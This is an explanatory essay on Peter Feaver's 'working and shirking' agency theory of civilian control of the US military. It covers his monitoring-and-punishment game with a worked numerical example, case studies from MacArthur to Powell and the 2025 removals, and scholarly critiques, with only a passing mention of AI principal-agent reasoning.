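# Peter Feaver's "working and shirking" theory of civilian control, and principal-agent analogies for AI

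## The problem of civilian control and what Feaver means by working and shirking

Civil-military relations is the study of how a state's armed forces, government and public deal with one another. Its central problem is civilian control, because a state needs an army strong enough to defeat its enemies, but an army that strong could also impose its will at home. In *Armed Servants* (2003), the political scientist Peter Feaver proposed a theory of how elected civilians keep control of the military, which he called agency theory. It borrows from economics the idea of a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. Civilians, as principals, choose how closely to watch the military. The military, as agent, decides whether to obey, based partly on whether it expects civilians to catch and punish disobedience. Writers on artificial intelligence also reason about principals and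 agents, though most draw on the economics and law of agency rather than on Feaver.

Feaver asks how civilians get the military policy they want in a settled democracy, above all the United States, where officers already accept that civilians are in charge. Such policy includes the size of the budget, the choice of weapons, and whether to send troops somewhere and how many. He mostly leaves aside the separate problem of preventing a coup. A military that would never seize power can still drain the country of resources, draw it into wars that the public does not want, or resist direction and pursue its own interests. It can do so without threatening force, because officers know more about war than most politicians and the public trusts them more. In the 2018 General Social Survey, as Blankshain (2020) reports in *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners*,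 60 per cent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in the military, against 12 per cent for the executive branch and 6 per cent for Congress. Feaver described the difficulty in an earlier article, *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), where he wrote that the military must be strong enough to do whatever civilians ask and "subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorize them to do".

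### The principal-agent problem

The theory starts from the trouble civilians have in directing a military that also advises them. Baker (2007), in *Agency Theory*, explains this problem with the example of a car owner who hears a noise he doesn't understand and takes the car to a mechanic. The mechanic both diagnoses the fault and repairs it, and he earns more from a large repair than from a small one. If he recommends a new gearbox, the owner cannot easily tell whether the car needs it or the mechanic is recommending it for the money.

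The problem arises because the mechanic and the car's owner want different things, and the mechanic knows more. The owner would spot a false diagnosis if he understood engines, and the mechanic would never offer one if he cared only about the car. According to Blankshain, these differences in goals and knowledge are the features of the economic model that carry over to soldiers and politicians. In the textbook version, a factory owner wants as much output as possible for a low wage, and an employee wants a high wage for little effort. Because output also depends on things besides effort, the owner cannot tell from the day's production how hard the employee tried.

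Like a mechanic who both diagnoses a car and repairs it, a general tells the president how dangerous an enemy is and what an operation would take, and his forces then carry it out. He might ask for an alarming number of troops because he would rather not fight, or because he is willing to fight but wants overwhelming force to lower the risk. Economists call this problem moral hazard, where an agent may act against the principal's wishes when the principal has difficulty observing what the agent does.

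Adverse selection comes earlier, at hiring. Every mechanic claims to be honest, and the owner has to pick one before seeing any work. Civilians face the same problem when they choose senior officers, because each candidate has reason to look more diligent and more obedient than he is. Feaver also thinks it at least plausible that the temperament that wins battles makes a soldier a difficult subordinate, in which case a president who selects for either fighting ability or obedience may lose the other.

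Economists disagree about how to remedy moral hazard. Some favor the best monitoring available. Others consider monitoring wasteful and would rather bring the agent's preferences closer to the principal's, so that there is less to monitor. Feaver draws on both approaches and adds the military's *expectation* of punishment to the theory. Economic models usually treat punishment as automatic once the principal has caught the agent shirking, but it may not be automatic when the agent is armed.

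### Huntington's answer, and what Feaver found wrong with it

When Feaver wrote, the standard account of civilian control was the one Samuel Huntington had given nearly half a century earlier in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Huntington argued that civilian control depends on the character of the officer corps. He saw officers as a profession, with expertise in the management of violence, a responsibility to the society that depends on them, and a corporate life with its own entry standards and ethic. In his view, civilians should settle policy and grand strategy, then leave operations and tactics to officers. Given that autonomy, officers would stay out of politics and obey willingly. Huntington called this arrangement objective control, and *Democracy at Arms* (Owens 2007) describes it as a bargain between civilians and soldiers. A professional officer corps, Huntington wrote, "stands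 ready to carry out the wishes of any civilian group" that holds legitimate authority, and it must carry out even decisions that run violently counter to its own military judgment.

Huntington's objective control is attractive because it is meant to make an army both safe and strong. The distance from politics that keeps officers neutral also leaves them free to become good at war. The more obvious ways of making an army safe also weaken it, such as underfunding it or meddling in its affairs until officers defer to politicians about how to fight. An officer who obeys because obedience is part of his identity will also go on obeying in a remote province where no civilian is watching. Owens reports that Feaver himself credited Huntington with grounding his theory in a logic derived from democratic theory, which Huntington's critics had failed to do. American officers still learn the theory.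 Brooks, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, who wrote that soldiers had grown up with Huntington's separate spheres "since their time as junior lieutenants".

The sociologist Morris Janowitz offered the main alternative in *The Professional Soldier* (1960). He argued that modern forces were coming to resemble a constabulary, and that officers should be politically aware and share many of the values of the society they serve. Feaver set this account aside because Janowitz also relied on professionalism for the daily management of the military.

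Huntington's claim that professionalism explains why officers obey is doubtful, first because it may be circular. Willing obedience is part of what he means by professionalism. If a general defies a president, a follower of Huntington can reply that the general was not a true professional, and then no case could ever count against the theory. Baker, who sets out this objection, also sees a way around it. Perhaps officers obey *in return for* autonomy, which would make obedience one side of an exchange rather than part of the definition of professionalism. That reading avoids the circularity, but it turns Huntington's theory into one about incentives, which is close to what Feaver proposed.

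Feaver also objects that Huntington's theory does not fit the Cold War. Huntington regarded American liberalism, with its individualism and its dislike of standing armies, as the gravest domestic threat to the country's military security. He predicted that the United States could not keep up the forces it needed against the Soviet Union unless its basic values turned conservative. The United States prevailed even though its values became more liberal during the Cold War. Feaver points to the civil rights movement, the expansion of New Deal welfare programmes and the growth of individual rights protected by the courts.

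The failed prediction by itself undermines only Huntington's views on ideology. A defender could give those up and still maintain that professionals obey. Feaver has further evidence, also relayed by Owens, that is harder to answer. By many of Huntington's own indicators, civilians did not adopt objective control during the Cold War. They habitually intruded into military matters, and the officer corps became more political and more like the civilian world. If military autonomy was what produced adequate security under civilian direction, the country should not have had that security without autonomy.

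### Working and shirking

Feaver needed a measure of civilian control finer than whether there had been a coup, and he borrowed the terms economists use for employees. By his definition, which Blankshain quotes, the military is *working* when it carefully and competently does what civilians asked, in the way they asked, and its conduct also strengthens their position as the ones who decide policy and set the limits of what they delegate. Any departure from this is *shirking*.

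Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, describes a shirking agent as one that carries out its tasks according to its own preferences instead of the government's. In ordinary speech a shirker is lazy, but in Feaver's sense a hard-working officer can shirk too. A commander who puts all his effort into a campaign that the president did not want, or fights it by methods the president ruled out, is shirking.

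What civilians want is more complicated than what a factory owner wants, and on page 61 of *Armed Servants* Feaver divides it into functional and relational goals. The functional goals concern the task:

- Is the military doing what civilians asked, including *how* they asked for it, where they expressed a view?
- Is it doing so to the fullest extent of its duty?
- Is it competent, by some reasonable standard, to do it?

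The relational goals concern who is in charge:

- Do civilians make the key policy decisions, in substance as well as in name?
- Do civilians decide which decisions to keep for themselves and which to leave to officers?
- Does the military avoid conduct that would weaken civilian supremacy in the long run, even while it carries out its orders?

The relational goals broaden the concept of shirking. A military could win a war exactly as ordered and still have shirked if its leaders had obtained the order by rigging the options they gave civilians.

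Inflated estimates are the clearest case. Suppose a president is considering an intervention that needs 50,000 troops, and his generals, who dislike the idea, tell him it needs 200,000. He drops the plan. Nobody disobeyed an order, and the president formally made the decision, but the generals determined it by misleading him about how many troops the intervention needed. Baker counts exaggerated threats and costs among the most likely forms of military shirking, since they also tend to enlarge the defence budget. Such exaggeration is hard to prove, because a high estimate may be honest and civilians who need military advice usually lack the knowledge to tell whether it is.

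Delay undermines the functional goals. Blankshain lists "foot dragging" and "slow rolling" among Feaver's forms of shirking, along with leaks to the press that undercut a policy or the people who make it. She also quotes the historian Richard Kohn, who observed that officers can carry out a decision in a way that frustrates its intent. Kohn's list of ways around civilian authority includes going to friends in Congress and appealing to public opinion through lobbying groups or retired generals. Such public lobbying may not violate any order, but it counts as shirking because it makes overruling the military politically harder and so weakens civilians' power to decide.

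In real cases, working and shirking are seldom easy to tell apart. In 2009, while President Obama was reviewing the war in Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal and other commanders pressed for a large new deployment and sought support for it in Congress, in the press and through public comments. Brooks records that they seemed dismayed when people thought they were limiting the president's options. McChrystal later described himself as a technician who had needed the troops to reach his objectives. Under Feaver's relational test, their sincerity does not settle whether they were shirking, because public pressure can narrow a president's choices whatever the motives behind it.

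In Feaver's theory, officers can disagree with civilian leaders without shirking. Through 2018 and 2019, Air Force leaders argued for keeping space operations in their own service rather than creating a separate Space Force. Harnly recounts that the Pentagon nevertheless delivered the plan President Trump had ordered for a new branch. That looks like working despite a wide preference gap, the distance between what the principal asks for and what the agent would have chosen. In a later article that Blankshain cites, Feaver accepted that a dissenting officer may speak up in private deliberations, give his private view to Congress when asked under oath, and use those same channels to correct the record if civilians misrepresent his advice.

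### What the military wants

The size of the preference gap depends on what officers want, and Feaver assumes that they care about three things, one of which is policy. A typical employee in the economic models has no stake in which strategy the firm adopts, but a soldier may die because of his government's strategy. He therefore prefers policies that do not risk his life needlessly and, when he must fight, prefers to have overwhelming superiority.

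Officers also want autonomy, which mostly means as little civilian interference as possible. Huntington thought autonomy fosters professional obedience. Feaver treats it as something officers value and civilians control, so civilians can offer more of it as a reward.

The remaining preference is for honour, which is where Huntington's argument enters Feaver's theory. The military's code of honour includes an ethic of subordination, which can restrain an officer who has every material reason to shirk. Feaver accepts this, but he treats honour as one of several influences on the military's preferences and denies that it can explain civilian control alone. This makes the theory more plausible than one in which soldiers obey only out of fear. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because when officers obey under light supervision, an observer may be unable to tell whether they are acting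 out of honour or to avoid punishment.

Soldiers also have a moral advantage that few employees have, because they are prepared to die for the country and the civilians who give them orders usually are not. Feaver thinks this strengthens an officer's position if he resists them, since the public may feel that the person taking the risk has earned a say.

### The right to be wrong

All this counts as shirking only if civilians are entitled to have their way even when they are mistaken. Feaver holds that "in a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong" (p. 65). Citizens decide matters of state through the representatives they elect, including matters on which experts know better. An officer who quietly corrects a bad policy may improve it, but he has made a decision that belonged to civilians.

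Feaver argues that soldiers have been right in disputes with civilian leaders less often than their admirers suppose. He cites Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command*, a study of wartime leaders such as Lincoln and Churchill who involved themselves closely in military decisions. But he thinks the military should obey even when it is right. It should argue against the folly, strenuously if need be, then carry out the order faithfully and leave the voters to punish the politicians. On page 302, in a passage Baker reproduces in the thesis from which his article grew, Feaver concludes that the republic would be better served "even by foolish working than by enlightened shirking". The reasoning is that voters can remove a president who blunders but not a general who overrules him. Other scholars dispute how far this principle can go.

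The principle separates the quality of a decision from the right to make it. In KUNC's *Foreign Policy Presidents Wrong Is His Right* (2011), a commentator called President Obama's decision that year about the war in Afghanistan extraordinarily risky and suspected electoral motives, but still held that Obama was within his rights as far as civil-military theory was concerned. In *Right or Wrong?* (2025), more than two decades after *Armed Servants*, Feaver still calls the right to be wrong the principal norm for democracies, while acknowledging that it strains officers' professionalism.

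## The monitoring and punishment game, and the American history it is meant to explain

Even with the right to be wrong, civilians still have to find out whether the military is carrying out their decisions, which takes a lot of effort. Feaver treats this as a game in the economist's sense, a situation where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Civilians move first by choosing how to monitor. Intrusive monitoring means audits, detailed reports and detailed rules, while light monitoring leaves officers mostly to themselves. The military then works or shirks. If it shirks, civilians detect this with some probability, which is higher when they monitor intrusively, and punish the shirking they detect with some probability.

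Economic models usually take punishment for granted, but a president who catches a general shirking has more to consider than a factory owner who catches an idle employee. Baker's *Agency Theory* relays Feaver's point that attempts to punish soldiers have often set off coups. Even where the military accepts that civilians may punish it, as Feaver assumes, a president may hold back because punishment is politically damaging.

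Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, explains this reluctance with the economist Gordon Tullock's theory of bureaucracy rather than Feaver's theory. Tullock distinguished courtiers, who owe their position entirely to a superior, from barons, who have enough wealth, charisma or expertise to defy him. Wood argues that the heads of the armed services have much of a baron's independence in practice, although they look like courtiers because the president appoints them. They have decades of specialised experience that presidents cannot easily replace, and voters think well of the military, so quarrelling with its leaders uses up a president's political capital. The service heads also answer to Congress, which may reward conduct that the president would like to punish.

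### How civilians monitor

Civilians first decide how much to delegate. They can write the strategy, draw up operational plans and set the rules of engagement themselves, though they then lose much of the benefit of having experts. For the work they do delegate, Feaver describes several tools, which run roughly from the least intrusive to the most:

1. *Contract incentives.* A firm can offer its employees a share of the profits. The military's nearest equivalent is autonomy, so civilians watch less closely when officers work.
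2. *Screening and selection.* Civilians set the terms on which people enter the military and rise in it, and so learn something about how those people are likely to behave.
3. *Fire alarms.* Third parties with their own reasons to watch the military, such as journalists, think tanks, conscripts or a rival service, report what they see.
4. *Police patrols.* Civilians investigate for themselves, through regular audits, compulsory reports and public hearings.
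5. *Revoking authority.* Civilians take a task back, or hand it to another body such as an intelligence agency.

In *About Face*, Swain (2014) traces the idea of fire alarms to a 1984 study by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz of how Congress oversees government agencies. They found that members of Congress leave much of the watching to their constituents and step in when complaints accumulate, as firefighters wait at the station for an alarm. This takes the principal little effort, but it works only if the third party can see what the agent is doing and wants to report it.

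Rivalry between the services can supply both the knowledge and the motive. In Wood's example from the Vietnam War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of service heads, recommended sending another 90,000 troops, but President Johnson wanted a small commitment. The Commandant of the Marine Corps broke with the other chiefs and proposed a plan that needed only 5,000 Marines, and Johnson accepted it. Johnson gained an option the other chiefs had not offered, but it came from an officer who had his own service to promote.

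Police patrols are difficult in an organisation as large as the military. Tullock imagined a ten-level hierarchy in which each level carries out 90 per cent of what it receives from above. By the bottom, only about 35 per cent of the orders survive (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). The Army's chief of staff oversees more than 450,000 active-duty personnel, so a president who sees a poor result cannot easily tell whether the chief shirked or the order was only partly carried out at lower levels. More paperwork does not necessarily help. According to Wood, the services play hundreds of wargames a year, and senior officials often do not read the reports, some of which are hundreds of pages long. The chiefs have also refused to give the Secretary of Defense the logs of their internal deliberations.

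A principal can judge an agent more easily when another agent is doing the same job. Wood recounts that during the Second World War, President Roosevelt noticed how little staff work lay behind his own chiefs' plans only when he could compare them with British ones. American law and agreements between the services now keep each service's tasks distinct, which removes many such comparisons.

### How civilians punish

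Feaver groups punishments into five kinds, which Baker sets out. Civilians can monitor more intrusively, which hurts because officers value autonomy. They can cut budgets and withdraw privileges, a fitting response to officers who exaggerated a threat to get more money. They can force an officer out of the service, or make him retire at a lower rank and on less money. They can use military law, under which a court may dismiss or imprison him. The fifth kind, which Feaver calls extralegal action, includes private rebukes, public reprimands, loss of access to the president and, at the extreme, Stalin's purges of the Soviet officer corps. Feaver also considered counting defeat in war as a punishment, but decided that wars are too rare for it to matter much.

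Civilians can use intrusive monitoring both to detect shirking and to punish it. If they already monitor as closely as they can, they cannot threaten closer monitoring as a punishment.

### The condition for working, and a worked example

Sulmasy and Yoo (2007), in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, put the military's side of Feaver's model into words. The military obeys when obeying pays better than following its own preferences, once it has subtracted the expected cost of discovery. That cost is the probability that civilians detect the shirking, times the probability that they punish it, times the size of the penalty. Feaver gives a chapter of *Armed Servants* to the formal model. In a simplified version, with notation that is not his, the military works when

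*g* < *d* × *p* × *L*

where *g* is what it gains by shirking rather than working, *d* is the probability of detection, *p* is the probability of punishment after detection, and *L* is the penalty. A wider preference gap raises *g*. Because the right-hand side is a product, a government that catches every act of shirking and never punishes any deters no better than one that never looks.

Some invented numbers show how the two sides' choices combine. The penalty for shirking is 10, and civilians detect shirking with probability 0.8 if they monitor intrusively and 0.3 if they monitor lightly. Civilians gain 5 if the military works or if they catch and punish shirking, and nothing otherwise. Intrusive monitoring subtracts from the civilians' payoff, but light monitoring does not. The table varies the military's gain from shirking, the chance of punishment and the amount that intrusive monitoring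 subtracts.

| Gain from shirking; chance of punishment; monitoring cost | If civilians monitor lightly | If civilians monitor intrusively | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) 1; 0.5; 2 | Expected penalty 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 = 1.5, so the military works. Civilians get 5. | Expected penalty 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the military works. Civilians get 5 − 2 = 3. | Light monitoring, working |
| (b) 3; 0.5; 2 | Expected penalty 1.5, so the military shirks. Civilians get 0.3 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.75. | Expected penalty 4, so the military works. Civilians get 5 − 2 = 3. | Intrusive monitoring, working |
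| (c) 3; 0.3; 0.5 | Expected penalty 0.3 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.9, so the military shirks. Civilians get 0.3 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.45. | Expected penalty 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4, so the military shirks. Civilians get 0.8 × 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 = 0.7. | Intrusive monitoring, shirking |
| (d) 3; 0.3; 2 | Expected penalty 0.9, so the military shirks. Civilians get 0.45. | Expected penalty 2.4, so the military shirks. Civilians get 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. | Light monitoring, shirking |

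In (a) the two sides want nearly the same thing, and even light monitoring deters the military from shirking, so civilians have no reason to monitor more closely. In (b) the military has more to gain from shirking, and only intrusive monitoring keeps it working. Civilians would give up as much as 4.25 for that monitoring, the difference between 5 and the 0.75 they would otherwise get.

In (c) and (d) the chance of punishment has fallen to 0.3, and the military shirks however closely civilians watch. Monitoring lets civilians catch and correct some of the shirking, but that is worth only 0.75 to them (1.2 minus 0.45), so they monitor intrusively when it costs 0.5 but not when it costs 2.

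The combination in (c), shirking under close supervision, depends on Feaver's point that punishment is not automatic. If it were, the expected penalty under intrusive monitoring would be 8, and the military would shirk only if it stood to gain more than that.

### The Cold War as intrusive monitoring with working

Feaver interprets the Cold War as a long period of outcome (b). As *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) summarises his argument, civilians and officers wanted different things, but intrusive monitoring was relatively easy and officers thought that civilians would probably punish shirking. Civilians therefore monitored the military intrusively, and the military worked.

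Feaver's main evidence about expected punishment is President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951. After China entered the Korean War, Truman settled on a limited strategy, and MacArthur publicly attacked it because he wanted outright victory. Truman was unpopular, while MacArthur was a war hero who, Sulmasy and Yoo write, came home to cheering crowds and addressed a joint session of Congress. If a weak president would dismiss such a popular general, a less famous officer could expect no better, and Feaver argues that the memory shaped officers' expectations for the rest of the Cold War. Later presidents also removed generals who spoke out. The Daily Beast's *When the Pentagon Top Brass Said No to the President* lists General John Singlaub, who lost his post in 1977 after criticising President Carter's plan to withdraw some troops from South Korea.

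There is good evidence for the intrusion. Johnson imposed restrictive rules of engagement in Vietnam and, Swain notes, chose some of the bombing targets himself. The claim that the military worked is less secure. The Air Force was told to plan a bombing campaign that would slow a Soviet advance across Europe, but it planned to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union instead, which Wood attributes to its preference for strategic bombing. Sulmasy and Yoo report another case from Feaver. After Vietnam, the military reorganised to rely more on reservists, so a president could hardly fight abroad without calling them up and winning broad public support first. By Feaver's relational standard, this counts against working because officers had narrowed a choice that belonged to civilians. "Working" can therefore describe only the general tendency of the period.

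### The 1990s as intrusive monitoring with shirking

In the 1990s many observers thought civilian control was in trouble. In 1994 the historian Richard Kohn described the armed forces as "out of control". In October 1992, while politicians were debating whether to intervene in Bosnia, General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, published an article under his own name opposing intervention. Sulmasy and Yoo also list military resistance to a large deployment in Haiti, to a treaty banning land mines and to the creation of the International Criminal Court.

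Feaver offered his explanation in an article, *Crisis as Shirking* (1998), and expanded it in *Armed Servants*. He argued that the country had moved from (b) to (c), with civilians still monitoring intrusively but the military now shirking. He gave three reasons: monitoring had become easier, officers expected less punishment, and the gap between what civilians asked for and what the military preferred had grown.

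Shirking becomes more attractive when the military expects less punishment or when the gap between civilian and military preferences widens. Lower monitoring costs explain why civilians kept monitoring even though it no longer secured obedience. In the worked example, if the chance of punishment falls and monitoring costs stay the same, the outcome moves from (b) to (d), where civilians give up close supervision.

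Owens gives Feaver's reasons for the fall in expected punishment. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs powerful, and Powell, chairman from 1989, was popular and politically skilled. President Clinton had an uneasy relationship with the military from the start, partly because of questions about whether he had avoided the Vietnam draft. Congress and the White House also disagreed about security policy, so an officer in trouble with one might find support in the other.

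Easier monitoring may also have changed how officers resisted. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as new technology lets civilians see more and officers feel they are losing autonomy, the two sides should bargain tacitly over how many resources the president will commit to a crisis. An officer whom the White House can watch in detail may have little room to shirk during an operation, but he can still press for more forces before it begins.

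### Powell, Clinton and the ban on gay service members

The best-known clash of those years began before Clinton took office, over his plan to end the ban on openly gay people serving in the military. In November 1992, according to The Daily Beast, Powell implied that he would resign if Clinton went ahead. Powell had very high public approval after the 1991 Gulf War, and his resignation would have badly hurt a new president whose standing with the military was already weak.

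The Joint Chiefs met Clinton and told him that they strongly opposed the change. According to Sulmasy and Yoo, the military then lobbied Congress to write the ban into law, coordinated with retired officers who could criticise the president publicly, and leaked warnings of mass resignations. Within a few months Clinton retreated to "don't ask, don't tell", a policy under which gay people could serve if they kept silent about it. A 2017 article from the think tank CNAS says Congress took the generals' side while brokering this compromise, which it put into statute. Congress repealed the law in 2010, which CNAS attributes in large part to military leaders changing their minds.

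Some of this conduct, such as the chiefs' direct objections to Clinton, was legitimate dissent in Feaver's terms. Clinton was also still president-elect in November 1992, so he was not yet Powell's principal. The leaks and the coordinated public criticism are much closer to shirking. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) compare the episode with MacArthur's and see little doubt that Powell and MacArthur were both insubordinate.

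Clinton did not need an audit to learn that the chiefs opposed him, so *d* was close to 1, and the outcome depended on whether he would punish them. He did not, and Powell stayed on as chairman. Dismissing Powell would have been difficult because he was a national hero and much of Congress also opposed the policy. The case supports Feaver's decision to separate punishment from detection, since a model with automatic punishment would have predicted that the chiefs would give way. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of his explanation, because neither the ease of monitoring nor its intrusiveness played much part.

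Congress complicates the reading further because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. The chiefs were therefore resisting one principal and getting what they wanted from another. Whether they shirked depends on whose wishes count, a question that doesn't arise in the simple game, which has only one principal.

### Can the same history test the model?

Feaver's account matches the broad course of events. Sulmasy and Yoo cite a study in which the political scientist Michael Desch found few serious problems of civilian control between MacArthur's dismissal and the end of the Cold War, and more frequent conflict afterwards. Huntington had led readers to expect the most strain during the Cold War. The timing of MacArthur's dismissal also fits, since it came before the decades of obedience that it is supposed to explain.

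Nobody observed the quantities in the model directly, so Feaver uses events such as a famous firing or the election of a president with little military credibility to infer what officers expected. These are reasonable clues, but a historian who already knows that the military shirked in 1993 will find it easy to decide that officers did not fear punishment. Different values can also produce the same behaviour. With monitoring at 0.5, the worked example gives intrusive monitoring with shirking when the gain is 3 and the chance of punishment is 0.3, and also when the gain is 4.5 and the chance of punishment is 0.5. Nobody could tell from the behaviour alone whether officers had become bolder or had come to disagree more with civilians.

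The end of the Cold War also changed many things at once. Desch explains the same pattern by arguing that civilian control is weakest when external threat is lowest. Suzanne Nielsen notes that others blamed Clinton's lack of credibility, Powell's activism or the chairman's new powers. Feaver can count all of these as causes of low expected punishment, so his theory is a good way of organising the explanations, but the episode cannot show that it is better than they are. Nielsen adds that observers never agreed on how serious the problem was.

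Even the outcomes are open to dispute. Feaver classes the Clinton years as a time of intrusive monitoring. Owens accepts the theory, but writes in the same article that there was "practically no civilian oversight of the uniformed military" under Clinton. If that is right, the 1990s belong under (d), and easier monitoring is no longer part of the explanation.

A fairer test would estimate officers' expectations before a dispute, perhaps from surveys, and then see whether they worked or shirked. The years just after Feaver's book offered a rougher test. Donald Rumsfeld, who became Secretary of Defense in 2001, supervised the military closely and had little patience with generals who disagreed with him, which should have led officers to expect more punishment for shirking. Yet Owens, writing in 2003, saw an unprecedented wave of leaks against Rumsfeld. He attributed the leaks to habits that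 officers had formed under Clinton, which he expected to change slowly. Expectations may well lag behind events, and Feaver's use of MacArthur assumes that they can last for decades. But unless the theory specifies how quickly officers revise their expectations, its defenders can explain obedience under a weak president or defiance under a strong one by pointing to an earlier administration.

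## What political scientists accepted and what they dispute

Scholars readily adopted Feaver's terms. In his 2005 review of *Armed Servants*, Claude Welch counted Feaver among the few scholars who challenge an established paradigm and succeed in "causing fundamental reconsideration". Maurer reports in *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025) that academics increasingly describe the president and his senior officers as principal and agent, whereas Huntington had assigned them separate spheres. Blankshain used the same terms in her primer for officers and officials.

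Scholars can use Feaver's vocabulary without accepting his explanation. They can call a leak shirking, for example, and still doubt that fear of punishment is what usually prevents leaks. Maurer, a law professor and retired Army lawyer, criticizes the model for assuming that both sides are rational, treating many people with different motives as a single player, and leaving out personal relationships. He also says it poorly fits officers whose work is partly political, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Any simple model leaves things out, so these criticisms matter only where an omission changes the answer. Treating the military as a single player did change the answer in the case of Vietnam, when the Marine commandant broke with the other chiefs.

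### Incentives or norms

*Principled Agents*, an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, builds on agency theory but gives more weight to culture. It argues that each armed service interprets ambiguous policy according to its own beliefs about war. Presidents often give vague instructions, and an officer has to work out what these mean before he can obey or disobey them. The Air Force planners who preferred to bomb targets inside the Soviet Union may have believed they were doing what the government wanted. The article also separates the period when officers advise on a policy from the period when they carry it out, because civilians and officers bargain in both.

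Feaver can answer that his model already counts honour among the military's preferences. He could likewise treat a service's attachment to strategic bombing as a policy preference that widens the gap between officers and civilians.

Feaver's theory handles loyalty well and interpretation less well. In his model, the military knows what civilians want and decides whether to do it. An officer who sincerely misreads an order thinks he is obeying it, so a heavier penalty gives him no reason to behave differently. Closer monitoring might expose the misunderstanding, but a clearer order would prevent it with less effort. A president who mistakes misunderstanding for disobedience will punish people who were trying to obey.

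Krebs, Ralston and Rapport (2021), in *No Right to Be Wrong*, cite some direct evidence of what officers believe, from a survey that the Triangle Institute ran in 1998 and 1999. In that survey, 7.9 per cent of officers agreed that senior officers, not senior civilians, should have the final say on whether to use force, compared with 44.4 per cent of civilians. The officers were not a random sample, but the difference is very large, and it suggests that officers had absorbed the norm of civilian supremacy better than the public had.

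On Feaver's account, the military was also shirking in these years. The two findings are compatible, because 67.9 per cent of the same officers thought it proper for the military to advocate publicly for the military policies it believed best for the country. An officer can accept that the president decides and still campaign to limit the president's options. Officers seem to have followed the norm much more closely in accepting the final decision than in lobbying beforehand.

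Feaver now puts more weight on norms. In 2025 he wrote of his 1996 article on the civil-military problem that he had been "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice". He said thirty years of American experience had shown how much norms matter, and he urged scholars to study the ones that build day-to-day trust between civilians and officers. On the podcast Chalkboard Politics, he described a constitution that deliberately shares control of the military among several branches, which makes friction unavoidable and the system dependent on trust and self-restraint. None of this retracts agency theory. The article he was reassessing predates the book, and the game predicts that civilians who trust their officers can monitor them lightly. But the game takes each side's preferences as given, so it cannot explain how trust grows or how people destroy it.

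Anyone who explains obedience by norms also has to say what a norm is. Maurer (2026), in *Defining the Civil-Military Relations Norm in American National Security Law and Practice*, complains that scholars rarely do, and that they confuse norms with habits, laws and their own views of how people ought to behave. He suggests that Feaver's right to be wrong may be a legal authority that the Constitution gives to elected civilians, though it could also be a norm if both sides regularly act on it. His definition has thirteen conditions and includes people's motives for complying, which are difficult to establish because counting acts of obedience doesn't show why people obeyed. When officers carry out a policy they think mistaken, Feaver's incentives explain their conduct if they obey because the president could otherwise have them court-martialled, while a norm explains it if they would have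 obeyed anyway.

### When civilians punish

Feaver's game requires a probability of punishment, and Bessner and Lorber tried to find out when civilian principals punish military leaders for shirking. They worked inductively from two cases, MacArthur under Truman and Powell under Clinton. They chose these because they regarded both as clear cases of insubordination, which let them concentrate on how each president responded.

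Bessner and Lorber compared Truman, who dismissed his general, with Clinton, who did not. They inferred that punishment depends on how much the issue matters and on whether the military supports punishing the offender.

MacArthur's case fits both conditions. Truman feared that the wider war MacArthur wanted could bring in the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs agreed that MacArthur should go, and their chairman, Omar Bradley, defended the dismissal before the Senate. Clinton would have needed the chiefs' support against Powell, but they were resisting him too, and the promise they opposed was not central to his presidency.

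The MacArthur and Powell cases differ in both the importance of the issue and the support of colleagues, so they cannot show which condition matters more or whether either is enough alone. The generals' roles may also have mattered, since MacArthur was a wartime field commander and Powell was the president's principal military adviser. A better test would include a general who defied the president on a vital issue with his colleagues' support and another who did so alone on a minor issue.

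If Bessner and Lorber are right about military support, the agent in Feaver's theory, the military, would hold part of the power to punish. A lone dissenter would run a real risk, but a united officer corps could shirk fairly safely, so a president would have good reason to keep the services divided.

More recent removals pose the opposite problem, because they followed no evident shirking. On February 21, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the chief of naval operations, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, and the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. Maurer notes that Hegseth did not accuse them of wartime failure, strategic mistakes or personal misconduct. In Maurer's account, they lost their posts because they were holdovers from a Democratic administration whose public positions on diversity clashed with the new administration's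 idea of a "warrior ethos".

Schake (2025), in *Avoiding Praetorianism in Civil-Military Relations*, takes the removals as a sign of health. One of her two tests of civil-military relations is whether the president can fire anybody he wishes, and she notes that the ranks did not complain. She adds that President Obama relieved nearly as many senior officers. Rosa Brooks, a law professor who has worked at the Pentagon, describes the removals in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* (2025) as a sharp and disturbing break with the past. But she does not doubt that they worked as control, and writes that "the civilians are most assuredly controlling the military".

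Feaver's logic is a reason for caution, because punishment deters shirking only if working offers some protection from it. In the worked example, an officer under intrusive monitoring faced an expected penalty of 4 for shirking, enough to deter him from a gain of 3. Suppose that officers who work also have a 0.2 chance of suffering the same penalty of 10. Their expected penalty for working is then 2, so shirking adds only 2 more, and the gain of 3 becomes worth taking.

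Removals can still produce obedience by changing who holds the posts. Brooks reports that the president replaced the officers with people he considered more loyal to his agenda, which narrows the gap between civilian and military preferences. But officers who expect to lose their posts for their opinions may withhold unwelcome advice that civilians need when they rely on military expertise.

### Countries where coups are possible

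Feaver doubted that his theory would apply well outside established democracies. He argued that civilians can punish soldiers only where soldiers are willing to accept punishment, and he thought this willingness existed in the United States and other advanced democracies but not everywhere. He allowed that the theory might contribute something where coups are a real threat. He wrote that a coup "represents the ultimate in shirking", because the old agent makes itself the new principal. But he expected the theory to need significant changes before anyone applied it to countries with frequent coups.

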